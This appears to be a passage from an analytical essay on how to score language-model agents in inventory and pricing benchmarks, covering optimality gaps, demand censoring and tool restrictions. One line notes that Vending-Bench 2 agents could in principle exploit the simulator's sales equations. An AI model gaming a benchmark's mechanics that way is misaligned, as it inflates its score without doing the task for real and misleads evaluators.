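The other 20 lost-sales problems have long or random lead times or higher demand, and Baek compared the models with the best of several tuned rules instead of an exact optimum. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the best rule on 19 problems at level 1 and on all 20 at level 2. For fixed lead times of 5 to 10 periods, with mean demand of 5 and a penalty of 4, its costs were about 2.5 to 4.1 per cent lower than the best rule's. Claude Fable 5 was less reliable, and its level 1 policy for one problem cost 23 per cent more than the best rule.

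A gap of −4 per cent shows that the best tuned rule cost at least 4 per cent more than the optimal policy, but not how close the model's own policy was to the optimum. In a problem with one warehouse and ten stores, GPT-5.6 Sol's level 2 policy cost 12 per cent less than the tuned rule, and its level 1 policy cost 22 per cent less than the rule. The level 2 policy was therefore at least 13 per cent above the lowest possible cost, ignoring simulation error.

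The size of a negative gap also depends on which rules the researcher includes in the comparison. For fixed lead times, GPT-5.6 Sol's level 2 program predicts how much stock will remain just before a new order arrives, orders enough to reach a target, and adds more when the prediction is uncertain. Without the adjustment for uncertainty, this is an existing method called *projected inventory-level control*, which was not among the tuned rules. Baek tested the two parts separately and found that the adjustment reduced cost by an average of only 0.45 per cent. Much of the model's advantage at long lead times therefore probably came from the existing method.

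Yang, Baxi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models*, report much larger savings, but against a weaker reference. In their system, a language model proposes ordering formulas, an optimizer tunes the numbers in them, and the model uses the results to propose better formulas. After ten rounds, the average cost over 30 lost-sales problems was 30.0 per cent below that of tuned base-stock policies. A version without the optimizer did much worse.

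Base-stock policies can perform poorly when orders take time to arrive and unmet demand is lost. In Baek's problem with a lead time of 10 periods, GPT-5.6 Sol's level 1 policy cost 15 per cent less than the best base-stock policy but only 2.8 per cent less than the best tuned rule. The 30 per cent saving that Yang and colleagues report could likewise be much smaller against a stronger rule.

### Answering directly or calling a solver

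A language model can also leave the calculation to existing software. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) built a system in which one model questions a shop manager until it has filled in a table of costs, lead times and other facts. A solver then calculates an ordering policy, and another model explains it. To test the system repeatedly, the researchers trained a language model on hundreds of real conversations to imitate a manager who gives incomplete or inconsistent answers.

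The system's costs were 32.1 per cent lower than those of GPT-4o, which held a similar conversation but chose the policy itself. This comparison doesn't show how far either was from the optimum.

Duan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o all the correct facts at the start, but its results did not improve significantly. This suggests that its main difficulty, at least in these tests, was calculating a good policy. They conclude that better prompts cannot close the gap, but they tested a model from 2024.

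Baek's results suggest that newer models can do the calculation themselves if they can run code. Without any computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly wrote simple formulas at level 1. Five of its six policies for lead times of 5 to 10 periods cost 3.5 to 13 per cent more than the best tuned rule. With the sandbox, it beat that rule on all six problems.

### Recall, calculation and judgment

A high score on the newsvendor problem may only show that a model can recall and apply the critical ratio formula. That skill is useful but narrower than judging well under uncertainty, because the prompt already reduces the uncertainty to a probability distribution, and the model only has to use the formula to calculate the order quantity.

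In Baek's experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a level 2 program without running any code, and the program beat the best tuned rule at all six lead times from 5 to 10. The model must therefore have known or reasoned out a suitable kind of policy. The program still had to find the right numbers for each problem by simulation when it ran.

Memorized answers to the published problems are unlikely to explain the results. Baek ran the same level 2 programs on 42 new lost-sales problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol's programs beat the best tuned rule on all of them. But the new problems differ only in their numbers, so they don't test whether a model could solve a kind of problem that researchers haven't already studied. Baek notes that measuring how much the models depend on the existing literature would require a model trained without it.

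The wording of the task also affected the results. In a separate test on queues, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly optimal when the prompt described one type of network. When the prompt covered many types, the model wrote a general rule whose cost was up to 98 per cent above the optimum on the small networks. The model needed someone to divide the problem into suitable classes before it could do well.

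In a real shop, the manager also has to estimate demand and anticipate what suppliers and customers will do. Zhao and colleagues tested part of this with the *beer game*, where a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and production plant each order from the next firm up. Small changes in customer demand can grow into large swings in orders further up the chain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the only model that showed no anchoring in the newsvendor task, produced the largest swings of the five models.

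## When the agent knows less than the solver

In most simulated shops, the agent isn't given the demand distribution and has to learn it from experience, while the solver uses the true distribution from the start. Part of the agent's shortfall is therefore money that no agent with the same information could have earned. In simple problems we can calculate this part exactly, and it ranges from almost nothing to most of the optimal profit.

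### Three values for one problem

The baker's loaves cost $1 and sell for $3, and demand is either 10 or 20 loaves a day. Suppose the shop is new and the baker doesn't know whether its location is good or poor, which are equally likely. Demand is 20 loaves on 80 per cent of days in a good location and on 20 per cent of days in a poor one. The baker trades for two days and sees the first day's demand before baking for the second.

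The first day is equally likely to be busy or quiet, so the best choice is to bake 20 loaves, which earns an expected $25. After a busy first day, the chance of a busy second day rises to 68 per cent, and baking 20 again earns an expected $30.40. After a quiet first day, the chance falls to 32 per cent, and the best choice is to bake 10, which earns $20. The baker therefore earns $25.20 on average on the second day. A baker who knew the location would average $27 a day, and one who foresaw each day's demand would average $30.

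| What the baker knows | Best expected profit over two days | Share of the known-distribution optimum | Share of the hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the shop has shown so far | $50.20 | 93% | 84% |
| The location | $54.00 | 100% | 90% |
| Each day's demand in advance | $60.00 | 111% | 100% |

The best expected profit on the agent's own information could be called the *own-information optimum*. More information never hurts a seller who can ignore it, so when we average over the possible demand distributions,

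own-information optimum ≤ known-distribution optimum ≤ expected hindsight optimum

The gap on the left is the cost of having to learn, which usually shrinks as a share of profit as the run gets longer. The gap on the right is the cost of chance, which remains in a longer run because nobody can foresee each new day's demand.

For the $12 product, the gap on the right has a simple form. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to M and leftovers are worthless. Let p be the price and r the critical ratio, so the profit on each sale is pr. The optimal order is rM, which earns an expected pr²M/2. A seller who knows demand in advance orders exactly that amount, sells M/2 on average, and earns an expected prM/2. The ratio of the first expected profit to the second is r.

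A perfect policy therefore scores 75 per cent of the hindsight optimum on the high-margin product and 25 per cent on the low-margin one. An agent that scores 25 per cent on the low-margin product may have made no mistakes, and may have done better than an agent that scores 70 per cent on the high-margin product.

### Charging the planner for foresight

Benchmark builders have a practical reason to use hindsight, because once all demand is known, finding the best plan is an ordinary optimization problem without uncertainty. But perfect information is often very valuable, as Balseiro and Brown (2019) point out in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, so the hindsight bound can be far above anything a real policy could earn.

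Brown and colleagues keep the planner's foresight but add a penalty for using it. Dropping the rule that decisions may depend only on current information is called an *information relaxation*. The bound remains valid only if the penalty averages no more than zero for a seller who follows that rule.

For the original baker, who is equally likely to need 10 or 20 loaves each day, the attainable optimum is $25 a day and the hindsight optimum is $30. Suppose the planner pays an extra $1 for every loaf baked on a busy day and gets $1 back for every loaf baked on a quiet one. A baker without foresight has to bake the same number on both kinds of day, so the charges and refunds cancel out on average.

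The planner can still see which kind of day it is, but it no longer gains from knowing. On busy days each loaf earns $1 instead of $2, so 20 loaves earn $20. On quiet days the first 10 loaves earn $3 each, or $30 in total, and any further loaf breaks even. The average is $25, exactly the attainable optimum. A penalty of 50 cents a loaf would have given $27.50, a looser but still valid bound.

Choosing the penalty without already knowing the answer is difficult. *Information relaxations, duality, and convex stochastic dynamic programs* builds penalties from straight-line approximations to an estimate of future value. The planner's problem then stays easy to solve when the original problem is convex, and the bounds can in theory be tight. For their inventory problem with unknown and changing demand, Brown and colleagues report tight bounds with relatively little extra computation. Such a bound,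 together with the simulated profit of any sensible ordering rule, can show roughly what a perfect score would be.

### What past demands are worth

Suppose an agent that sells the $12 product knows the costs but has seen only five past demands and does not know the shape of the demand distribution. A natural approach is to apply the critical ratio to the five observations. At high margin the agent needs to cover at least 75 per cent of them, so it orders the fourth smallest. At low margin it needs to cover at least 25 per cent, so it orders the second smallest.

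For the high-margin product, the fourth smallest of five demands averages 200 units, and the optimal order is 225. For the low-margin product, the second smallest averages 100, and the optimal order is 75. Both have a standard deviation of about 53 units across samples. By the earlier formula, the lost profit is the squared error divided by 50, which averages $69.64 a round for each product. That is 7 per cent of the optimal profit at high margin and 62 per cent at low margin, so the same rule with the same amount of data scores 93 per cent on the first product and 38 per cent on the second.

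| Past demands seen | Average score, high margin | Average score, low margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | −133% |
| 5 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 | 98% | 87% |
| 50 | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 97% |

These scores are for one reasonable rule, and other rules can score higher. The rule above tends to order too much at low margin, so an agent that ordered the smallest of the five demands there would average 57 per cent. An agent that also knew demand was uniform from zero, but not its upper end, could estimate that end from the largest of the five demands. It could then order 87.5 per cent of that largest demand at high margin and about 29 per cent at low margin, and average 97 per cent on both products. A single sentence in the prompt about the shape of demand can therefore raise the score more than 50 extra observations would.

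Levi, Roundy and Shmoys proved in 2007 that, for any demand distribution, a seller who plans from a large enough sample of past demands will, with high probability, have a mismatch cost close to the minimum. The sample size needed for a given accuracy depends on the costs, not the distribution, and grows as the critical ratio approaches zero or one. The guarantee does not cover profit. In the five-demand example, both products have an expected mismatch cost 21 per cent above the minimum, but one earns 93 per cent of its optimal profit and the other 38 per cent.

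Leaving the learning period out of the score can make a known-distribution optimum a fairer benchmark. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) has models set prices for 100 periods without telling them how customers respond. After each period the model sees what it sold and earned. Its score is its profit over the last 50 periods divided by the profit from optimal prices in those periods. In the low-margin example above, leaving out the learning period, which includes some heavily negative rounds, would raise the average score to between 94 and 97 per cent.

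Under this arrangement, mistakes in the first 50 periods don't count against a model's score, so a model that experiments wildly at first can outscore one that makes money while it learns. The model also has to keep learning, because customers' sensitivity to price keeps shifting in a steady or cyclical pattern that it has to work out.

In tests from December 2024 to March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 83 per cent of the optimum with one product and 59 per cent with ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro earned 69 and 39 per cent. Fish and colleagues report that newer models, up to November 2025, generally scored higher.

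### The choice of prior

To compute an own-information optimum, the solver needs a *prior*, which describes what the agent believes before it has seen anything. In the new bakery, the prior was that good and poor locations are equally common. According to *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem* (Besbes and Muharremoglu, 2013), Herbert Scarf was the first to study inventory control with an unknown demand distribution, in 1959, using this Bayesian approach for a seller who observes all demand.

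The method treats the seller's belief about demand as part of the state, alongside the stock, so dynamic programming works as before. After each period, the seller multiplies the probability of each possible demand distribution by the probability that distribution gave to the demand that occurred, then rescales the results to add up to one. The resulting policy is optimal on average over the prior, which is a disputed standard.

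Suppose the bakery is in a good location. A reference policy that starts from even odds of a good location bakes 20 loaves on the first day and has an expected profit of $65.20 over the two days. A second reference policy, which starts from a one-in-five chance, bakes 10 on the first day and has an expected profit of $51.20. Each policy is optimal for its own prior. An agent that bakes 10 loaves and then 20 has an expected profit of $54, which is 83 per cent of the first policy's profit and 105 per cent of the second's.

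The probabilities that a simulator uses to generate problems are an obvious candidate for the prior, but a reference that uses them has an advantage over an agent that hasn't been given them. Leaving them out raises a different problem, because a language model already has its own prior about demand. For example, its orders may reflect higher swimwear sales in summer even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Nobody can write down this prior in full, so the best profit possible on the model's information can't be computed exactly.

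A benchmark builder may not need to solve the Bayesian problem exactly. *The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* studies a seller who updates a prior but always orders the best quantity for the current period, ignoring the value of learning. Under very general conditions, this seller almost surely learns the right order eventually. For perishable goods, the profit lost by ignoring the value of learning is negligible in many practical cases. The builder could therefore use this simple policy as a reference, but would still have to choose a prior.

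### When sales hide demand

A shop that sells its last loaf at noon doesn't know how many it could have sold by closing time. Its records show only sales, which are the smaller of demand and stock. This loss of information is called *demand censoring*. Besbes and Muharremoglu give the example of a seller with 15 units who faces demand for 20. A seller who sees only sales learns that demand was at least 15, but not that it was 20.

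Censoring gives the seller a reason to order more than today's profit would justify. Suppose a loaf costs $2 and sells for $3, and demand is either 10 loaves every day or 20 every day, with equal probability. The eleventh loaf has an even chance of selling, so it loses 50 cents on average, and a baker who thinks only about today bakes 10. Those loaves always sell out, so the baker never learns whether demand is 10 or 20.

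| How the baker behaves | Expected profit over three days | Share of the known-demand optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only sales and always bakes 10 | $30.00 | 67% |
| Sees only sales and bakes 11 on the first day | $39.50 | 88% |
| Sees all demand | $40.00 | 89% |
| Knows demand from the start | $45.00 | 100% |

The extra loaf works as an experiment. If it sells, the baker knows there are 20 customers and bakes 20 from then on. Besbes and Muharremoglu call this the "stock more" result and describe versions of it in several Bayesian studies, including one by Lariviere and Porteus in 1999.

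Their own analysis uses no prior. It measures worst-case *regret* over a class of distributions, where regret is a policy's expected cost minus the cost of ordering optimally with the true distribution. When demand comes in units that are large compared with typical demand, a seller who sees all demand can keep total regret below a fixed limit however long the run. If the seller sees only sales, the lowest achievable regret grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of periods. To achieve it, the seller must occasionally experiment by ordering more than the current best estimate. When demand varies almost continuously, regret grows logarithmically whether the seller sees all demand or only sales, and the seller doesn't need deliberate experiments.

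In all these cases the regret per period falls toward zero, so a good learner should approach 100% of the known-distribution optimum over a long run with stable demand. This doesn't hold if demand keeps changing.

The problem nearly disappears if the seller also learns whether any customer left empty-handed, even without a count. Besbes and Muharremoglu show that regret then stays below a fixed limit again. In the bakery, this signal is worth 50 cents over three days, because the baker can find out about the other customers without baking the eleventh loaf. Reporting stockouts therefore changes the problem the agent has to solve, and readers need to know whether a benchmark's simulator reports them to interpret the score.

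Treating sales as demand is a costly error. An agent selling the high-margin $12 product might put the mean and standard deviation of recent sales into the formula for normal demand. If it starts by ordering 150 units, its sales average only 112.5, so it lowers its order, which lowers its recorded sales again. It settles at about 125 units and earns 80 per cent of the optimum. *Confidence Intervals for Data-Driven Inventory Policies with Demand Censoring* shows that correcting the data first, though intuitive, gives inconsistent estimates, meaning that they don't settle on the right values even with unlimited data.

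People also order less when they can't see unmet demand. In the experiments in *Observation Bias*, this censoring generally lowered orders for both high-margin and low-margin products. It made under-ordering of high-margin products worse and partly offset the usual over-ordering of low-margin ones. An agent with the same habit could score higher on a benchmark with only low-margin products without reasoning any better.

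### A denominator that no policy can reach

InventoryBench, the benchmark in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, gives its agents five past demands, as in the calculation above, and then lets them order for about 50 periods. The products don't spoil, and the only cost of leftover stock is storage. Agents see all demand, even when the shelf is empty. Of the 1,320 instances, 720 use invented demand patterns, such as sudden jumps and gradual trends. The other 600 use a year of H&M's weekly clothing sales, with product descriptions and dates.

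The denominator is the full profit margin on all demand, which is at least as high as the hindsight optimum. To reach it, a policy would need to foresee demand and have stock on the shelf before its first order could arrive.

The paper compares a base-stock rule with three methods that use a language model, either alone or combined with the rule. The rule caps each order and treats all past demand as a sample from one unchanging distribution. The scores below are for Gemini 3 Flash. The column for stable demand excludes instances with random delivery times.

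| Method | All 1,320 instances | Stable demand only | Stable demand, minimum share of the known-distribution optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 94% |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 77% |
| Model forecasts, rule orders | 0.501 | 0.780 | 92% |
| Rule recommends, model orders | 0.538 | 0.771 | 91% |

The last column isn't in the paper, but its published settings are enough to calculate it. With immediate delivery and normal demand, the best possible expected score is

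1 − σφ(z) / (rμ)

where r is the critical ratio and z the matching point of the standard normal distribution. For a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, this gives 0.80, 0.91 and 0.97 at the benchmark's three critical ratios of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The average over all four stable distributions is about 0.885. In the other half of these instances, orders take four periods to arrive and the shop opens with no stock, so it can't sell anything in the first four of 50 periods. A delay can't help in the remaining periods either, so the best expected score there is at most 0.92 times 0.885, or about 0.81.

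Even a seller who knew the distribution would therefore average no more than about 0.85 on stable demand. The rule, which had to estimate the distribution, scored 0.802. Apart from some luck in the few demand sequences that the benchmark uses, it earned at least 94 per cent of what that seller could expect. A reader who saw only the 0.802 might conclude that the rule missed a fifth of the profit it could have earned.

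No similar calculation is available for the full benchmark, so it is unclear how close 0.538 is to a perfect policy's score. In a third of the instances, each order has a one-in-four chance of never arriving. The rule keeps counting lost orders as stock in transit and scores only 0.154 on these instances. The best combination scores 0.385, partly because the model can notice that an order is overdue. A perfect policy might score slightly or much higher than 0.385.

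A classroom experiment gives some indication of the room for improvement. On three instances based on real sales, the combination in which the model places the orders averaged 0.482. Students who saw the rule's and the model's recommendations before ordering averaged 0.534, so at least that score was attainable on those instances.

The model alone seems to have kept similar stocks whatever the costs, much as GPT-4 did in the newsvendor experiments. Missing information does not explain this weakness, because every agent was given the profit margin and the storage cost. As the critical ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods that ended with leftover stock rose from 47 to 60 per cent under the rule, but only from 74 to 76 per cent under the model alone.

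### A reference with hidden information

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with an "oracle". The models run a simulated supermarket with 96 products for up to 180 days. They set prices, choose what to put on the shelves and order from suppliers whose quality they can only infer from customers' reviews and return rates.

The oracle is a fixed set of rules. It stocks the two historically most profitable products in each category, charges the price that earned the most in past records, and buys from the supplier with the highest quality. It reads supplier quality directly from the simulator, along with the hidden effect of each news event on demand and supply. Zhang and colleagues also tuned it on the same setting they tested in. They state that it "is not an optimal policy".

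The oracle finished with a net worth of 131,510. GPT-5.5 did best among the seven models, with 24,351, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 10,121. Only these two models lasted all 180 days. For most models, the reported score is the best of several runs, so an average run would probably have done worse.

GPT-5.5's net worth is 19 per cent of the oracle's. Starting with 30,000, GPT-5.5 lost about 5,600 over the period, while the oracle gained about 101,500. Both paid 600 a day in rent. Before rent, GPT-5.5 made about 102,000, or 49 per cent of the oracle's roughly 210,000.

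These percentages don't measure how close a model came to the best profit it could have made. The oracle isn't optimal, so a very good agent might beat it. It also uses facts that the agents couldn't see, so matching it might be impossible. The models could have looked up past prices and suppliers' return rates, and many of them placed orders without checking, so some of the gap is clearly avoidable, but the comparison can't show how much.

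### A reference that reads the agent's reports

Deb and Krishnan designed STOCKTAKE to separate what an agent fails to notice from what it fails to act on. The agent restocks one product for 26 weeks and tries to keep total cost low. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six hidden problems can arise, involving demand, the cheapest supplier, freight rates, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal. The agent sees only their symptoms in a weekly report, such as longer waits for a berth at the port. It must write down its reasons for each order.

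For each of the six hidden conditions, the reference policy runs a *Bayes filter*, a program that keeps a probability for every possible state and updates it from the same weekly reports. Suppose the filter assigns probability 1 to the canal having been on alert last week. The simulator then closes the canal with probability 0.50 and produces a false alarm with probability 0.20. Both cut ship traffic in the same way in the first week, so after such a drop the filter calculates the probability of a real closure as 0.50/0.70, or 71 per cent.

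To choose an action, the policy draws about 200 possible futures from these probabilities. It tests a short list of orders, routes and protective measures against each future, assuming a base-stock rule places all later orders, and picks the cheapest. Deb and Krishnan average the policy's cost over 20 runs on each simulated history. The floor policy is a base-stock rule that ignores every symptom and each week orders up to a target of about 93 units.

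The *skill score* is the agent's saving relative to the floor, divided by the reference's saving. In the first history, the floor cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, so Claude's score was 0.26.

Four models each played all 50 histories once in July 2026. A separate language model read the agents' weekly reasons and recorded which problems each agent named. The histories fall into three groups. "Isolated" histories have short, separate problems, "persistent" ones combine weeks of port congestion with rising demand, and "compound" ones have three or more problems at once.

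| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill score | 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Isolated problems | 0.21 | 0.54 | −0.14 | −0.62 |
| Persistent problems | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.24 | −0.68 |
| Compound problems | 0.86 | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Hidden problems named | 88% | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| Histories cheaper than the floor (of 50) | 42 | 40 | 21 | 28 |
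| Correctly diagnosed weeks with a stockout | 26% | 34% | 24% | 26% |

All four models identified nearly the same share of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began, but their costs differed widely. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that ignores symptoms, although they identified problems slightly sooner than the other two. Bad runs explain part of this shortfall. DeepSeek beat that rule in 28 histories and had a median score of 0.15, but its average was −0.23.

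Claude lost money by ordering too little, and DeepSeek by spending too much on a short disruption. In the first history, Claude recognized the port congestion early and skipped a sea order. Later, when it had no stock left, it stopped ordering by sea because 104 units were already on the way, even though the port was delaying them. Its shelves were then empty for four straight weeks. In another history, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 units, although 117 were already in transit and demand was about 20 a week. It scored −1.45.

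The stockout figures are harder to interpret, because running out in a correctly diagnosed week doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to act. Stockouts occurred in a third of the weeks when the models diagnosed the problem correctly, compared with 11 to 19 per cent of the weeks when they missed it. Deb and Krishnan explain that the worst weeks are both the easiest to notice and the hardest to supply. A stockout may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. For these reasons, they don't rank the models on this measure.

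They conclude that the models fail mainly in acting on their beliefs, not in forming them. The evidence is strong where a model does worse than the floor policy, because that policy needs almost no information the models lacked. The prompt gave them the costs, the delivery times and the approximate weekly demand.

The gap between a model and the reference is weaker evidence, because the reference knows the simulator's exact probabilities. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge this advantage, but it matters more than they allow. The grader checks whether a model names the problem, but the right order also depends on how long the problem will last. In the simulator, port congestion has an 85 per cent chance of continuing each week, up to a limit of eight weeks, so it lasts about five weeks on average. This information isn't in the prompt. When Claude skipped its order, it planned to "reassess next week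 once conditions hopefully ease". A seller who knew the probabilities would have expected a much longer wait. The grader counted Claude's diagnosis as correct, so the cost of its wrong expectation appears as a failure to act.

Missing probabilities can't explain everything Claude did. By the time it stopped ordering by sea, it had observed the congestion for weeks. The prompt also included the rule that a blocked port holds each arrival for a week, so units ordered then would still have arrived.

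The reference isn't an upper limit either. Its beliefs are exact, but it considers only three order sizes and never pays for the canal and supplier inspections that agents can buy. The models beat it in 33 of the 196 scored runs, and GPT-5.4's average of 0.86 on compound problems may be further from the best possible result than it looks. Repeating the test with the simulator's probabilities in the prompt would show how much of the remaining gap comes from not knowing them.

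## When the agent's actions differ from the model's

The agents in STOCKTAKE can pay for inspections that its reference policy never buys. In other benchmarks, the agent can set prices or bargain with suppliers while the solver only chooses order quantities. An agent with more options than the solver can score above 100 per cent. If it has fewer options, even perfect play may score below 100 per cent.

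### A free price and a capped order

Suppose a shop buys a product for $2 and sells 100 − 10p units a day at a price of p dollars. Demand is certain, so the shop orders exactly what it will sell. A solver that takes the price as fixed at $4 orders 60 units and earns $120. An agent that can choose the price earns (p − 2)(100 − 10p), which is highest at p = 6. At that price the agent sells 40 units and earns $160, or 133 per cent of the optimum the solver found for the fixed price.

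The solver's profit is not an upper bound here, because the solver's options did not include charging $6. The inflated score can also hide mistakes. An agent that charges $5 earns $150 and scores 125 per cent, even though $5 is not the best price.

For the opposite case, suppose the ordering tool rejects anything over 100 units. On the high-margin $12 product, expected profit rises with every unit up to the optimal order of 225, so the agent should order 100. Its expected profit is then $700, or 69 per cent of the optimum. On the low-margin product, the optimal order is 75, so the limit doesn't reduce profit and a perfect agent scores 100 per cent. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the agent was worse at ordering high-margin products.

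Giving the solver the same options as the agent fixes both problems. An order limit is easy to add because the solver only has to exclude the forbidden quantities, but letting the solver choose the price takes more work.

### Choosing the price and the order together

Economists have studied the newsvendor problem with price as a choice since Whitin in 1955. Petruzzi and Dada (1999) review and extend this work in *Pricing and the Newsvendor Problem*. One way to solve the problem is to use the critical ratio to find the best order quantity for each price. Expected profit then depends only on price, and the solver finds the price that maximizes it.

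To make the earlier example uncertain, let demand be equally likely to fall anywhere within 20 units of 100 − 10p, and let leftovers be worthless. The critical ratio is (p − 2)/p. With the best order for each price, the expected mismatch cost is 40(p − 2)/p, so expected profit is

(p − 2)(100 − 10p) − 40(p − 2)/p

Expected profit is highest at a price of about $5.88, slightly below the $6 that would be best if demand were certain, because mismatch cost rises with the price. This result depends on how demand varies. If demand could instead be up to 50% above or below its average, a higher price would also reduce the variation, and the best price would be about $6.24.

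| What the shop does | Expected profit | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Charges $5.88 and orders 48 | $133.46 | 100% |
| Charges $6 and orders the best quantity, 47 | $133.33 | 99.9% |
| Charges $6 and orders mean demand, 40 | $130.00 | 97% |
| Charges $4 and orders the best quantity, 60 | $100.00 | 75% |

When the agent can set the price, its score on this problem mostly measures pricing. An agent that charges $6 but ignores the critical ratio loses only 3 per cent of the optimal profit, while one that charges $4 and orders the optimal quantity for that price loses a quarter of it.

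The timing of the agent's pricing decision also matters. *The Dynamic Pricing Problem from a Newsvendor's Perspective* considers a seller with a fixed supply who chooses prices over time. It treats this as a price-setting newsvendor problem with *recourse*, meaning the seller can still act after placing the order. In the example above, a shop could order 40 units, observe demand, and then charge whatever price between $4 and $8 sells exactly 40. Its expected profit would be $160, or 120 per cent of the best profit with a price set in advance. A benchmark that lets agents change prices during the day therefore needs a solver that can also change them.

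### Restrictions in the tools and the prompt

Restrictions that come from the format of the tools or the wording of the prompt are harder to see than an order limit. If a supplier sells the $12 product only in cases of 150, the best possible score is 89 per cent at high margin and zero at low margin.

Some restrictions on an agent's actions are too vague to model exactly. In 2025 Anthropic and the benchmark company Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Willison (2025), in *Project Vend*, quotes part of the prompt, which told Claude that the shop's machine held about 10 products per slot and the storeroom about 30 of each, and not to make orders "excessively larger than this". A shopkeeper can follow that instruction, but computing an optimal policy requires a numerical limit, and limits of 35 and 60 may give different optima.

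The prompt also told Claude that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A cash limit like this can act as an order limit that changes over time. A seller of the high-margin product with $300 can afford only 100 units at $3 each on the first day. The first day's sales have an 81 per cent chance of paying for a full order of 225 units on the second. Over two days, the best expected profit is about $1,649, compared with $2,025 for a seller with plenty of cash. The gap shrinks over a longer run as the seller builds savings.

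A limit on tool calls can prevent an agent from making some decisions at all. If the two-day soup shop could order only once, its best plan would be to buy 2 tubs on the first morning. This plan would earn $7.56 on average, or 89 per cent of the $8.44 the shop could earn by reordering when the shelf was empty.

An agent that forgets earlier results can't learn from them. The baker in the last section who saw only sales had good reason to bake an eleventh loaf to test demand. A baker who forgot each day's result overnight would gain nothing from that test and should bake 10 loaves every day. That baker would earn 76 per cent of what a baker with a memory could.

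Language models have a version of this problem because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run exceeds the limit, the software *compacts* the history by replacing older parts with a summary. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that did much better with its reasoning effort set to "High" than to "Max". At Max, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and compacted its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects the model forgot more as a result, though the tests didn't separate forgetting from other effects of longer reasoning.

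### Which restrictions belong in the problem

A restriction belongs in the decision problem if every player would face it. If a tool accepts at most 100 units, no human, program or language model can order 225 through it. Adding this limit to the solver avoids wrongly blaming the agent for the missing 31 per cent. The same applies to the starting cash, which a dynamic program can track as part of the state.

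Forgetting is different because it depends partly on the agent. If a benchmark compared a forgetful model with the best policy for a forgetful seller, the model could score 100 per cent while earning far less than a competitor with a better memory. A business choosing between them would want to know about that difference. It would also want to know if a model writes orders in a form that the tool can't read, because the business loses the sale even if the model calculated the order correctly.

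A researcher who wants to know whether a model can solve inventory problems learns little from a formatting error. Memory loss may also come from the benchmark's design, which determines when the history is compacted and whether the agent has a notes tool. Running out of tool calls can reflect both the benchmark and the model, because the benchmark sets the number of calls and the model controls how they are used. An agent might use its last call to check the weather and then be unable to order.

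Reporting two percentages can separate these effects. If an agent in the soup shop is allowed a single order and buys only 1 tub, its expected profit is $4.89. This is 58 per cent of the profit from unrestricted ordering and 65 per cent of the best profit possible with one order. The first percentage measures the performance of the whole arrangement, including the limit on orders, while the second measures how well the agent used the order it had.

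### A simulated business without a ceiling

Agents have much more freedom in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2. An agent searches the internet for suppliers and negotiates with them by email. It chooses what to sell, sets prices and moves stock from a storeroom to the vending machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

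The price-setting newsvendor would not be an upper bound for an agent that can bargain over the unit cost, because it takes that cost as given. In the example with certain demand, bargaining the cost down from $2 to $1 raises the best possible profit from $160 to $202.50. An agent that achieved this profit would score 127 per cent against a solver that chose the best price and order quantity at the original cost.

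Adding negotiation to the solver is much harder than adding price, because other language models play the suppliers and the agent can write anything to them. The Bellman equation would need the probability of every reply to every possible email, and nobody can write these probabilities down.

Andon Labs designed the benchmark to have no ceiling. An agent could in principle stock goods far more valuable than snacks, persuade suppliers to give them away, and exploit the equations that determine sales. Customers' willingness to pay presumably limits profit, but the limit is unknown.

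Andon Labs' newest benchmark, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, lets agents do even more. They invent their own businesses and compete to make money in the real world, so a solver would need a model of the whole economy. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, was listed with two sales and a loss of $503.

### Where the $63,000 comes from

In place of a maximum, Andon Labs estimated what a "good" year in Vending-Bench 2 would earn. It made three assumptions:

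- The player sells the most profitable items that models found in the first runs.
- The player negotiates suppliers down to half price.
- The player takes about the first 60 days to work out the best way to stock the machine.

It used these to calculate a profit of $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or $62,212. Adding the $500 of starting cash gives $62,712, close to the published figure of roughly $63,000.

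Each assumption is plausible, but none comes from solving the problem. The total would fall to about $50,000 if the player needed two more months to find the best setup, and it would rise if the player found a better product or a cheaper supplier. The estimate also counts no profit from the first two months, when a good player would probably earn something. It is not an upper bound on profit, and no one has achieved it.

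Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted, which is some evidence that hard bargaining is realistic. But this only compares two models, so it doesn't show that a good player could get half off every supplier's normal price.

Epoch AI writes that top models capture only a small fraction of "skilled-human performance", as if someone had measured that performance, but it is an estimate. The only human result, $844, comes from the original Vending-Bench, a different version of the benchmark, so it isn't evidence for or against the estimate.

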